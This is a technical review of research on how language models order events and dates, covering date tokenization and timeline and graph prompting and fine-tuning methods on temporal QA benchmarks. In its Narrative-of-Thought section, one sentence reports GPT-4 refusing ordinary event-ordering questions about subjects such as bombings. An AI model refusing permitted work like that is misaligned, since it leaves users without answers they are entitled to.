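Changing the format of a date also doesn't change the facts, but it changes the tokens that the model receives. Llama 3 and GPT-4o split 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, into "102", "716" and "06". The first token contains the month and the first digit of the day, and the second contains the last digit of the day and the first two digits of the year.

In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) rewrote the dates in about a thousand questions to produce 6,500 versions. GPT-4o-mini got 71% right when slashes separated the day, month and year, and 61% when nothing separated them. Slashes add tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain the lower score without them. The slashes probably help by showing where each part of the date begins and ends.

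Bhatia and colleagues blame the splitting of dates more generally. They scored how badly each model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits dates. Across six models and four historical periods, worse splitting went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.61). But the models also differ in size and training, and GPT-4o-mini's results suggest another cause. Its tokenizer splits dates from 2000 to 2009 about as badly as dates after 2025 (0.31 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the model got 68% of the earlier dates right and 58% of the later ones. Dates after 2025 were presumably rarer in its training text, which may matter more than how the tokenizer splits them.

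The link between date splitting and accuracy also varies by language. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.97 on date arithmetic in Hausa, but only −0.17 in English. The researchers speculate that models see split dates often enough in widely used languages to learn to piece them together.

Bhatia and colleagues looked for signs of this repair inside four Qwen2.5 models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's internal numbers as input, to tell whether two dates in a prompt were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy by layer 4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and by layer 12 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models repair split dates sooner.

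The results for 2010 to 2025 don't fit this explanation well. The larger model needed 17 layers and the smallest never reached 80%, although the tokenizer splits these dates less than older ones. A simpler explanation is that two random dates from the same 15 years look more alike than two dates from different centuries, so they are harder to tell apart. The results for 2025 to 2599 support this, because the models needed the same number of layers for that wide range as for dates before 2010.

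Split dates are unlikely to explain many errors about stories. The only dates in the passage about Mira are the names of months, and few of the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues contain a full date.

### A position signal inside the model

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal for order in two Llama 3.1 models, but it tracks the order of the text. They gave the models the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a detective novel, followed by two 50-word extracts, and asked which extract had appeared earlier. The models did little better than chance when the extracts were close together, but got at least 70% right when the extracts were far apart. People who had recently read the novel showed a similar pattern.

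To check whether the models were using the plot, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked the models about the new order. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then searched the attention heads for a signal that rose or fell steadily with position in the text, fitting it first to a long list of random nouns so that it would not depend on any story.

In each model, one attention head in particular retrieved the position of extracts. When the model reached an extract at the end of the prompt, this head attended to the extract's first appearance and retrieved a value for its position. Pink and colleagues tested whether the models used this value by removing it from the head's output. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15%, to nearly the level of guessing. In the smaller model, making the value 1.75 times as strong raised accuracy by up to 9%.

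This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the signal changed the answers. But if the last chapter describes a murder that happened before the first chapter, this signal would put the murder last. The signal could be one reason models fall back on narration order. Pink and colleagues tested only the order of passages, so their results don't show whether the same head affects answers about when events happened.

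### Errors that a timeline would remove or copy

If a model writes one timeline and uses it to answer both questions about Mira's course, it can contradict itself only by misreading the timeline. But if the timeline wrongly dates the studio rental to the previous December, the model will answer both times that the course began after the rental, and both answers will be wrong. Contradictory answers would have warned the user of an error. Comparing several timelines, as Eirew and colleagues did with their five graphs, would preserve some of that warning.

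A timeline can also put every date in the same clear format, so the model doesn't have to reinterpret each one for every question. The first interpretation still has to be right. If a writer means 6 October by 06/10/1990 and the model enters 10 June, every answer that uses the date will be based on the wrong month.

Listing the timeline's entries in chronological order would also make their position in the text match the order of events, so position would no longer mislead the model. But position may not help much, because the Llama models did poorly on extracts that were close together in the novel, and all the entries in a short timeline are close together.

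Familiar event orders, tense and narration order can mislead a model as it reads, before it writes a timeline. If it wrongly assumes that the illness came before the visit to the doctor, it will list the illness first, and the finished timeline will not show the mistake. Writing a timeline could still reduce such errors if having to place every start and end makes the model recheck the wording of the passage. Sakhawat and colleagues consider this more promising than using logic to correct the answers afterwards, but they did not test it.

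## Prompting a model to write a timeline before it answers

In-context translation is the simplest way to try out a temporal graph, because only the prompt changes. Most of the prompts that researchers have tested raised scores. But these prompts usually also include instructions to reason in stages, check the work and mark the final answer, and any of these could explain the improvement.

### NeSTR on one question

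*NeSTR* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt with five stages. In one example, the question is where the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked before Concordia Seminary. He worked at Valparaiso University from 1946 to 1949 and at Concordia from 1949 to 1953.

1. The model rewrites each fact in the form relation(subject, object, start, end). This gives works_for(Pelikan, Valparaiso University, 1946, 1949) and works_for(Pelikan, Concordia Seminary, 1949, 1953).
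2. It draws an inference from these records. The first job ended in the year the second began, so Valparaiso came directly before Concordia.
3. It checks that at least one of the records supports this conclusion.
4. If the check finds a problem, the model reflects on what might have gone wrong, such as a misread date or a missing event, and makes a small repair. Here there is nothing to repair.
5. It writes "Valparaiso University" between tags that mark the final answer.

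Some questions ask about a period instead of another event. A fact that lasts from $s$ to $e$ is relevant to a question about the period from $q_s$ to $q_e$ if

$$s \le q_e \quad \text{and} \quad q_s \le e.$$

Suppose the question is where Pelikan worked from 1950 to 1952. Valparaiso fails the test because his job there ended in 1949, before the period began, and Concordia passes. If the question were about 1949 to 1950, the answer would include both employers, since the rule counts a job that ended in the year the period began.

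The language model carries out every stage itself, and it checks its conclusion against the records it wrote rather than the passage. If it had attached the wrong dates to an employer, the conclusion and the records could still agree. The matrix experiment had the same weakness, since most of DeepSeek's networks were consistent even when they were wrong.

The notation also requires a start time and an end time for every fact, and it has no field for "before". For the version of Mira's story without months, the model would have to leave the times blank or make them up.

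Two earlier methods, both described in *AdapTime* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used similar records but ran code on them. QAaP (2023) turns the question and the relevant events into Python dictionaries with fields for subject, relation, object and time, then uses handwritten functions to pick the best candidate answer. Event-AL (2024) extracts events in a similar form and uses a Python-based solver. NeSTR relies on a model instead, which is less reliable than code but better at handling varied wording.

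### Staged reasoning and notation

Liang and colleagues tested NeSTR on two benchmarks, each with an easier and a harder part. TimeQA-Easy questions are mostly about periods that the passage states directly, while TimeQA-Hard questions are about dates that don't line up with the stated ones. TempReason-L2 questions are about what was true at a given time, and TempReason-L3 questions are about what came before or after another event. The table shows exact-match scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with parts of the prompt removed.

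| Prompt | TimeQA-Easy | TimeQA-Hard | TempReason-L2 | TempReason-L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.4 | 44.7 | 35.7 | 44.8 | 49.7 |
| Full NeSTR | 93.7 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| Without symbols | 86.5 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| Without consistency check | 89.3 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Without reflection | 90.2 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Symbols only | 88.3 | 88.2 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

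The full method scored 35.5 points higher than the plain prompt. When the model reasoned in ordinary language instead of symbols, but still checked and reflected, it gained 30.4 points, or 86% as much. When it used the symbols without the other stages, it gained 31.3 points. So the notation and the staged reasoning each produce most of the gain alone, and combining them adds only four or five points.

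This suggests that much of the improvement comes from something the versions share. They all make the model write more before it answers, and they may all make the answer easier for the scoring program to find. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary chain of thought with a marked answer, which would have been a useful comparison.

The symbols added about 7 points on both parts of TimeQA and about 3 on TempReason. The check and the reflection each added about 4 points on TimeQA and 5 to 9 on TempReason. Liang and colleagues also tried writing the facts in first-order logic (a standard formal language) and as Python dictionaries. On TimeQA-Hard, first-order logic scored 81.6% and Python dictionaries 80.5%, about as well as the full method. On TempReason-L3, they scored 76.6% and 80.0%, both lower than the version without symbols.

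The "symbols only" score on TimeQA-Hard, which is 6.5 points above the full method's, may be a mistake. Every other version that asks for written reasoning did about 12 points worse on the hard questions than on the easy ones, but this one scored almost the same on both (88.3% and 88.2%). It also scored 93.4 on both under a second measure, which gives partial credit. Someone could have entered the results for the easy questions twice. If the true gap were 12 points, the version's average would be about 78%, not 81%.

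It is also unclear what this version does. Liang and colleagues describe it as relying only on temporal rules and logic. But the program in *STAIR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tries fixed rules first, could settle only 28% of TimeQA-Hard with those rules alone. If the 88.2% is right, GPT-4o-mini must still have been interpreting many of the questions, so the score doesn't measure how well symbols work without a model's judgement.

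### Plain prompts and answer format

NeSTR's largest gain is for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 7.1% with the plain prompt to 71.1% with NeSTR. The low starting score is almost certainly due more to answer format than to poor reasoning.

The partial-credit measure, an F1 score based on the words in an answer rather than on labels as in the earlier sections, helps to show this. If the reference answer is "Valparaiso University" and the model replies "He worked for Valparaiso University", exact match is zero. But two of the reply's five words are in the reference, so precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57. A model that gives correct answers in long sentences will therefore have a much higher F1 score than exact-match score.

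With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same on the two measures. It got 13.0 on both for TimeQA-Easy, 15.1 on both for TimeQA-Hard, and less than 0.1% on both for TempReason. Long-winded answers and many wrong ones would have earned partial credit, so the scoring program most likely found no answer in most of the replies, perhaps because the model left out a tag.

Another experiment supports this. The TISER paper, which proposes a rival prompt, also tested the same model with its own plain prompt, and the model got 51.0% on TempReason-L2 and 40.1% on TempReason-L3. So NeSTR's gain of more than 60 points on these questions is weak evidence that symbols help.

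Answer format probably explains part of GPT-4o-mini's gain too. With the plain prompt on TempReason-L2, it scored 35.7% on exact match but 58.2 on F1, which suggests that it often gave the right name with extra words. Averaged over the four sets, NeSTR raised exact match by 35.5 points but F1 by only 24.8. Even the F1 gain may overstate the improvement in reasoning, because F1 also penalises extra words.

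The prompt's scores seem reliable, because Dai and colleagues reran it and got closely matching results. It is unclear what those scores should be compared with.

### TISER as a prompt and as training

TISER, a method introduced in 2025, has the model write a timeline in plain language. The model first reasons about the question, which helps it identify the relevant events. It then writes a timeline of them, reviews its work, corrects it if necessary, and answers. TISER has been used both as a prompt for unchanged models and as a format for fine-tuning.

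Prompting small models to write a timeline first had modest and uneven effects. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.0% to 55.2% on TempReason-L2 and from 40.1% to 51.6% on TempReason-L3, but Mistral-7B fell from 22.0% to 20.8% on TempReason-L2. The developers suggest that models without special training may not follow the format well enough to benefit from it. GPT-4o, a stronger model, improved from 63.3% to 72.2% on *Test of Time*, the benchmark of invented facts.

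Some answers in *Test of Time* are dates or durations, and exact match is a crude measure for these. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) point out in *Time to Revisit Exact Match* that it scores small and large errors the same. An answer one day off scores zero, just like one ten years off. The nine-point gain could therefore leave out improvements that brought wrong answers closer to the truth.

Fine-tuning helped far more. The developers trained small models on examples of the stages written by larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's average over five test sets rose from 57.9% to 91.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 25.2% to 88.7%. The five sets are the four that NeSTR used, plus TGQA, the synthetic stories by Xiong and colleagues. The training examples came from the same five datasets, so these averages show how well the models learned familiar kinds of question.

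Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.5% on TGQA after training on TGQA alone, but only 46% to 55% after training on any one of the TimeQA or TempReason sets. Training on dated facts about careers apparently doesn't carry over well to stories, even synthetic ones.

The developers also tested the fine-tuned version with stages removed. Their published averages for three of these variants are about ten points lower than the averages of the individual scores, so the averages below are recalculated from those scores.

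| Stages | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| All | 91.1 |
| No initial reasoning | 83.1 |
| No timeline | 82.3 |
| No reflection | 80.0 |
| Only reasoning | 70.4 |
| Only a timeline | 68.2 |
| None (standard prompt) | 56.3 |

Writing a timeline helps here, but no more than the other stages. Removing the timeline lowers the model's score by 8.8 points, while removing reflection lowers it by 11.1. The model also does slightly worse with only a timeline than with only free reasoning. NeSTR's results are similar, although they come from an unchanged model and a different notation.

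In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the TISER prompt averaged 80.2% with GPT-4o-mini, five points below NeSTR. NeSTR without symbols scored almost exactly the same as TISER, which makes sense because it is also staged reasoning in ordinary language. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two prompts tied at 71%.

### Choosing the steps to suit the question

NeSTR and TISER put every question through the same stages. Deng and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on simple questions. In their method, AdapTime, the model first decides which of three actions a question needs:

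- It can reformulate the question as simpler ones. "Where did Pelikan work in 1950?" becomes "Where did he work?" and "Which of those jobs did he have in 1950?"
- It can rewrite the passage in an explicit format, such as a timeline, a temporal graph or code.
- It can review its answer by finding supporting sentences in the passage and revising the answer if they conflict with it.

Deng and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary chain of thought, a comparison the NeSTR experiments did not include. The table shows average exact match on the same four benchmark parts, with 1,000 questions from each.

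| Model | Worked examples only | Chain of thought | AdapTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1 | 24.1 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 42.9 | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 65.1 |

AdapTime scores only 1.9 to 3.4 points higher than a chain of thought. LLaMA-3-8B's jump from 2.1% probably partly reflects another format problem. For the other two models, a chain of thought produced between about half and two thirds of AdapTime's gain.

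With DeepSeek-V3, the researchers also tested each action alone. Rewriting averaged 64.5%, reformulating 64.3% and reviewing 64.2%, which is too close to rank them. A written timeline therefore scored about one point higher than a chain of thought, and splitting the question helped nearly as much. Making the model follow all three steps in a fixed order gave 64.6%, so letting it choose among them added about half a point.

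On TimeQA-Easy, rewriting alone scored 86.4%, a point higher than the full method. A model may need only clearly stated facts to answer a simple question.

Deng and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens, which may have made the rewriting less effective. That is enough to list one person's jobs but could be too short for a timeline of a long document. For long documents, *Chain-of-Timeline* first extracts a topic from the question, such as someone's career history, and records only the events relevant to it. It writes the timeline in a notation modelled on SQL, a database language.

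### Mostly dated facts

Timelines are easy to write for TimeQA and TempReason because the datasets mostly supply the dates. Liang and colleagues define the task as answering questions from factual statements with explicit timestamps. Copying 1946 and 1949 from a sentence into a record takes much less interpretation than deciding whether Mira's course overlapped her studio rental.

The program by Dai and colleagues recognises patterns such as "from ... to ..." and then compares dates. The texts are so regular that these rules could answer 77% of the questions in TimeQA-Easy, 77% in TempReason-L2 and 91% in TempReason-L3 without a language model. The rules did much worse on TimeQA-Hard, partly because of how its questions are worded. For example, "between Apr 1987 and Nov 1988" may not match the dates of any one fact, so the program has to decide whether to look for a fact that covers the whole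 period or one that only overlaps it.

Dai and colleagues also report that their program can't compare durations, handle negation, combine several temporal steps or work out an order that the text only implies. Questions about stories often require these abilities, but the program does well on TempReason without them, which suggests that the benchmark seldom tests them.

The amount of text also matters. On TempReason-L3, NeSTR's input averaged about 700 tokens, including the instructions. Deng and colleagues used much longer documents, with an average of more than 4,300 tokens per question even when the model wrote no extra steps. Qwen-3-8B got 84.9% on the short version with NeSTR, while DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, got 49.8% on the long version with AdapTime. The prompts differ too, and a long document may not state every fact that the answer requires. Still, the weaker model's 35-point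 lead suggests that most of the difficulty was in finding the facts, not in comparing their dates.

These benchmarks therefore test inference more than reading, and most of the inferences are short. NeSTR's score on TempReason gives little reason to expect that making a model write a timeline first would correct a misread flashback. The method by Eirew and colleagues is a closer test of this, because the model outlines a timeline before labelling events in news summaries. But the method also combines five attempts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the outline.

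### A story before the graph

Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024), in *NARRATIVE-OF-THOUGHT*, gave models a goal, such as a business change, and a shuffled list of short event descriptions without dates. The models had to produce a graph of which event leads to which. The method reverses the usual direction by having the model first write a story that links the events in order, then use that story as a guide to write the graph.

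The input looks like an unfinished Python program. Each event is a numbered or lettered function, and the model must fill in two empty functions, one with the narrative and the other with the list of relations. Zhang and colleagues chose this format because events and relations are unordered sets, which code represents naturally, and because the models had trained on code. The prompt also contains five solved examples, with short stories that GPT-4 wrote from the correct graphs.

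The scores below are F1 for the links in the graph, averaged over three datasets of everyday activities and news events.

| Model | Graph directly | Chain of thought | Story first, no stories in the examples | Story first, with example stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 21.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 24.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 24.7 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Writing the story brought LLaMA-3-8B's score close to GPT-3.5's 45.7. GPT-4 scored 50.3, though it lost points by refusing to answer questions about subjects such as bombings. Plain, factual example stories worked best. Writing a story slightly lowered Gemma-7B's score unless its examples also contained stories.

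A likely reason for the gain is that models are trained on far more stories than abstract graphs. To tell a story, the model has to put the events in a plausible order, which it does using patterns learned in training about how such events usually go. The task supplies no passage that could contradict those patterns, so Narrative-of-Thought tests how well a model can recall familiar orders rather than how well it can work out an unfamiliar order from a text.

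The graph also didn't always follow the story. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the graph with the story in 600 of LLaMA-3-8B's outputs, with some human checks, and found 72.8% alignment. So an intermediate text can improve the final answer without fully determining it. The same could be true of a timeline, so a model may write a correct timeline and then give an answer that isn't based on it.

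Fine-tuning again did much better than prompting. On ProScript, the dataset of everyday activities, fine-tuned versions of the three models scored 69 to 72, compared with 21 to 39 for the story prompt. Humans scored 89.

### Newer models and harder questions

Reasoning models already write long intermediate steps, so they may gain less from being required to write a timeline. The most recent comparison, *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), reworked hard questions from TimeQA so that many involve unstated time limits, several people or a hypothetical change, such as supposing an event never happened. Other language models judged whether each answer was correct in meaning, which makes the scores depend less on answer format.

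The TISER prompt raised the score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, from 51.3% to 59.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 47.4% to 54.6%, and two small Qwen models gained 6.7 points each. The stronger models gained at least as much as the small ones. GPT-5.4's exact-match score rose by a similar amount, from 28.8% to 37.6%, which suggests that shorter answers don't fully explain the gain.

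This is the best evidence that a capable model can still benefit from such a prompt. But GPT-5.4 can run with different amounts of reasoning, and the gain is evidence about reasoning models only if the model also reasoned at length under the plain prompt. The TISER prompt also asks for reasoning and reflection, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the timeline. A prompt based on TG-LLM, the graph method by Xiong and colleagues, raised GPT-5.4's score to 57.1%.

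Yang and colleagues' own method, TCR-Agent, reached 70.4% with GPT-5.4. The model extracts a graph of dated events and their causes, and software puts the graph into a consistent form. The model then checks the graph against the original passage and corrects it before answering, which it does not do in NeSTR. Removing the graph-building step lowered the score by 7.3 points, more than removing any other part. Removing the final process of checking, reasoning and reflecting lowered it by 5.2 points.

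Here the explicit structure mattered somewhat more than the staged reasoning, unlike in NeSTR. This may be partly because some questions are about what would follow if an event were removed, which a graph of causes is well suited to answer. The benchmark may also favour the method, since the researchers designed the two together.

Among 200 Qwen-3-8B answers examined for each method, 13.0% failed with the graph because the model applied the wrong rule to the facts, compared with 13.8% with TISER. For this small model, a better record of the events did little to prevent that kind of error.

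### Costs of a required format

A required format can also make answers worse. Mistral-7B lost 1.2 points on TempReason-L2 with the TISER prompt, and LLaMA-3-8B scored 16.5% on TempReason-L3 with a chain of thought but 14.5% with AdapTime. Both losses are small. Both models are weak, so following the instructions may have interfered with answering the question.

Asking a stronger model to revise its work can make its answers less accurate. Deng and colleagues tested self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, on DeepSeek-V3. Compared with worked examples alone, it raised exact match on TimeQA-Hard from 68.8% to 76.4% but lowered it on TimeQA-Easy from 80.8% to 77.6%. When a model is usually right, there are more correct answers that revision can make wrong. Self-refinement also used more than 10,000 tokens per question on TempReason-L3, compared with about 4,900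 for AdapTime and 4,600 for a chain of thought.

NeSTR needs less computation because it does everything in one reply. When Dai and colleagues ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, the replies averaged 288 to 462 tokens and took about three to four seconds each. That is little computation for one difficult question, but it is unnecessary for questions that simple date-matching rules can answer.

A more serious problem arises when the model can't produce a good timeline. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLM Reasoning* points out that extracting a timeline and then reasoning from it gives a model two chances to go wrong. In *TLG* (2026), for example, a model reconstructed a timeline of the actions in a video, and a program answered questions by applying logic to it. All three versions tested did worse than letting the model answer directly. The model couldn't tell precisely when brief actions took place, and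 the logic turned its timing errors into wrong answers. Stories without dates could cause the same problem if a model has to commit to start and end points that the text leaves vague.

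## Fine-tuning a model to translate text into a temporal graph

A model that writes poor timelines might improve if it is trained on good ones. But labelling every pair of events in a passage by hand is slow, and training takes hundreds or thousands of passages. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce texts and matching graphs automatically.

### Learning from an older program

In *Neural Language Modeling for Contextualized Temporal Graph Generation*, Madaan and Yang (2021) used existing software for the labelling. They took 89,597 *New York Times* articles on subjects such as murder, kidnapping and terrorism and ran them through CAEVO, a program from 2014 that combines hand-written rules with statistical classifiers. CAEVO treats almost every verb as an event. Madaan and Yang removed verbs such as "said", relations labelled "vague" and relations the program scored as low-confidence,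 which left about a sixth of the original relations. They also attached a subject and an object to each verb, because otherwise "A called B, after which B called C" would produce a graph in which "called" comes after "called".

This gave them about 890,000 short passages with graphs, averaging 3.3 events each. They used most of these to fine-tune GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write the graph in DOT, a standard text notation for graphs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored close to zero on a simpler version of the task that only required naming one event.

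More than 92% of the fine-tuned model's graphs were valid DOT, but their content was less reliable. On hand-labelled news articles, the model had an F1 of 45 out of 100 for events and 8 for relations, compared with 49 and 9 for CAEVO. The relation scores are low partly because a relation counts only if the system has also found both events. CAEVO had an advantage because its developers had trained it on articles from the same collection.

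Missing events greatly lowered GPT-2's scores for relations, because a model that leaves out an event also loses every relation involving that event. On the hand-labelled articles, GPT-2's F1 was about a third lower for events and more than two thirds lower for relations than on articles like those it had trained on.

A model trained this way can learn CAEVO's mistakes, but GPT-2 sometimes avoided them. One article mentions that Mr Grier, ordained as a minister in 1986, testified on 9 December that he had visited Mr Simpson a month earlier. When the question was which event came after the visit, CAEVO's answer was the ordination, while GPT-2 correctly gave the testimony. Madaan and Yang examined 100 of GPT-2's answers that had been counted as wrong because they differed from CAEVO's, and found that 10 were correct.

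### Stories written from graphs

Xiong and colleagues avoided unreliable labels by working in the opposite direction. They started with a graph and had a model write a story from it, so they knew the correct graph in advance. They built their dataset, TGQA, in five steps:

1. They took a database of dated facts called YAGO11k, picked an entity such as a person, and collected the facts connecting everything within three links of it.
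2. They replaced the names with others of the same type, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Beverly Adams became Isabella Thompson, and Edmonton became Lancaster.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote a story that was supposed to include every fact. It tended to leave out when events ended, so they listed starts and ends as separate facts.
4. A program generated questions and answers from the graph using fixed rules.
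5. GPT-3.5 read the story and tried to date each event. If it failed, a person checked whether the story had left the event out. People also checked all the test stories in full.

TGQA has 400 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, each with about 30 questions. One story is about a man named John Thompson, and its timeline is:

- 1921: John Thompson is born in Weston
- 1942: he starts to own Pearl Network
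- 1947: he and Sophia Parker marry
- 1953: the marriage ends
- 1967: he stops owning Pearl Network
- 1988: he dies in Riverside
- 1995: Sophia Parker dies in Lancaster

(The original has nine entries because it lists the start and end of the marriage once for each spouse.) One question is whether he owned Pearl Network before he married. Another is whether he owned the company for longer than he was married. The answer to the second is yes, because he owned it for 25 years and was married for 6.

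### Translating, then reasoning

TG-LLM adds two trained adapters to Llama-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that changes how a model behaves while its original numbers stay fixed. The first adapter turns the story into a timeline, guided by keywords from the question. The second takes the timeline and the question, but not the story, and writes a chain of thought followed by an answer.

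The second step also receives some calculations in advance: the order of the dates, several of the gaps between them, and the order of those gaps. For John Thompson, these could include 1967 − 1942 = 25, 1953 − 1947 = 6 and 6 < 25, so the model would have little to do except find the right line. The lists aren't always complete. In one example, a character owns a company from 2005 to 2013, but the list of dates stops at 2010, so the model has to calculate the eight years of ownership itself.

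### Selecting chains of thought

The second adapter needs examples of good reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote several chains of thought for each training question, working from the correct timeline. Xiong and colleagues discarded every chain that ended in a wrong answer and sampled from the rest, giving each remaining chain $c_k$ a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}(c_k)}$, where

$$\text{score}(c_k) = \log P(a^* \mid c_k) + \gamma \log \frac{P(a^* \mid c_k)}{\bar{P}(a' \mid c_k)}.$$

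$P(a^* \mid c_k)$ is the probability that a model gives the correct answer after reading the timeline, the question and the chain. The logarithm is averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers don't score worse for their length. $\bar{P}(a' \mid c_k)$ is the average probability of the wrong answers, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours chains that make the right answer likely, while the second favours chains that make it much more likely than the wrong ones.

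Suppose the question about Pearl Network has two chains and $\gamma$ is 1. The first chain contains a calculation of both durations, and the model then gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1. The second contains only the remark that he owned the company for a long time, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Then $e^{\text{score}}$ is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the first chain and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for the second, so the first has a 90% chance of being selected. Always taking the best chain would be simpler, but the training examples would be less varied.

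The filter checks only the final answer. TGQA has three kinds of true-or-false questions, and a chain with bad arithmetic can still end in the right answer to one. The scoring makes such chains less likely to pass but doesn't check their steps. In the puzzles by Zhou and colleagues, small models often reached right answers through invalid steps.

### Altering the graphs

In training, the second adapter works from correct timelines. In use, it gets timelines that the first adapter wrote, which can contain mistakes. To prepare it for this, and to stop it memorising particular names and dates, Xiong and colleagues added altered copies of the training examples. There are four kinds of alteration:

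- They remove events that neither the question nor the chain of thought uses, such as the two deaths in John Thompson's timeline.
- They replace relations with synonyms, so "owned" becomes "run" and "was married to" becomes "became life partner".
- They change all the names. John Thompson becomes James Brown, and Pearl Network becomes Iris Inn.
- They move every date by the same number of years. He now owns the company from 1952 to 1977, which is still 25 years.

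The question and answer stay the same for the first two alterations, but for the other two they change to match the new names and dates.

None of these changes resembles a serious reading error. The altered timelines never give an event the wrong year or omit one that the question depends on, because the answer would then no longer follow from the timeline. The model learns to ignore harmless differences, but it can't learn to recover a missing event because it no longer has the story.

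An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that access to the original text can matter a lot. TCR-Agent, which checks its graph against the passage, fell from 70.4% to 57.2% with GPT-5.4 when they replaced the text of 30% of the graph's events with irrelevant text. With the same replacements, a version without the final checking and reasoning stage scored 42.3%, below the 51.3% GPT-5.4 got from a plain prompt with no graph.

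### What each part added

The table shows results on TGQA. Each row from the third to the sixth adds one part of the method. The last column is a second measure that depends less on how a model words its answer. A program gives the model a set of candidate answers and takes the one assigned the highest probability as the model's answer.

| Model and method | Exact match | Accuracy among candidates |
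|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, prompted chain of thought | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on chains of thought | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| With a temporal graph | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| With selected chains | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| With altered graphs | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| With precomputed gaps (full method) | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4, prompted chain of thought | 82.1% | not measured |

The full method scored 15.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on exact match, and the graph alone added 2.9 of those points. On the second measure, the graph added only 0.6 of 11.4 points, so part of its small gain on exact match may have come from clearer answers. Differences this small are uncertain because the test's roughly 3,000 questions cover only 100 stories, and one badly translated story can affect many answers.

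The graph may still be important, because the other parts might work only in combination with it. To test this without a graph, the researchers could have used the same scoring formula to select chains written directly from the story, and they could have changed the names and dates in the stories too. They did neither, so the graph's own share of the improvement is unknown.

It is also uncertain how much each of the other parts contributed. A more detailed breakdown of the results gives 75.3% instead of 72.3% for the version with selected chains. If the higher figure is correct, selecting the chains added 7.8 points rather than 4.8, and altering the graphs added 2.9 rather than 5.9.

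Xiong and colleagues also had people check 100 chains of thought for errors. This check is more useful for distinguishing reading errors from inference errors. The table shows the share of chains with each kind of error.

| Error | Prompted with examples | Fine-tuned, with selected chains and altered graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the graph led to a wrong conclusion | 10% | 5% |
| Used the wrong information, such as a wrong date | 13% | 3% |
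| Contradictory logic | 13% | 5% |
| False background fact, such as 1978 being after 1983 | 31% | 4% |

Most of the improvement was in inference. Mistakes in the graph were the least common problem before training and about as common as the others afterwards. Their fall from 10% to 5% amounts to only a few chains and is hard to explain, because selecting chains and altering graphs train the second adapter, not the one that writes the graph. The fall could be chance, or the second adapter may have become better at working around faulty graphs.

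GPT-4 did better than TG-LLM without using a graph. It got 82.1% with one worked example and 84.8% with none, although GPT-3.5 had to extract the answers for the second score and may have made mistakes. TG-LLM, with 13 billion parameters, came close to a much larger model, but even in 2024, someone who could use GPT-4 didn't need the fine-tuned model for these questions.

### Results on other datasets

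Xiong and colleagues also applied the method to TimeQA and TempReason, whose texts come from Wikipedia. The table shows exact-match scores. GPT-4's score on each dataset is from the better of two prompts.

| Model and method | TimeQA-Easy | TimeQA-Hard | TempReason-L2 | TempReason-L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, prompted chain of thought | 51.8% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on chains of thought | 55.0% | 33.2% | 25.6% | 28.5% |
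| TG-LLM | 66.4% | 63.1% | 42.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.6% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 43.1% |

The TG-LLM paper describes its model as comparable to or better than GPT-4 on every dataset, but the model was ahead only on TimeQA-Hard, by 1.3 points. Its lead over the other versions of Llama is much clearer. One possible reason is that translating a long article also filters it, since the timeline for a question about someone's jobs contains mainly jobs. That filtering could help even if the result weren't a graph.

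To test whether the skill carries over to other datasets, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on TGQA and then tested it on TimeQA and TempReason. It did better than the same model given worked examples in the prompt instead, and they conclude that the ability to translate text into graphs and reason about time is general. But Llama-2-13B was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so practice with almost any set of questions and short answers might have helped it. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on TGQA's stories and answers without the graphs.

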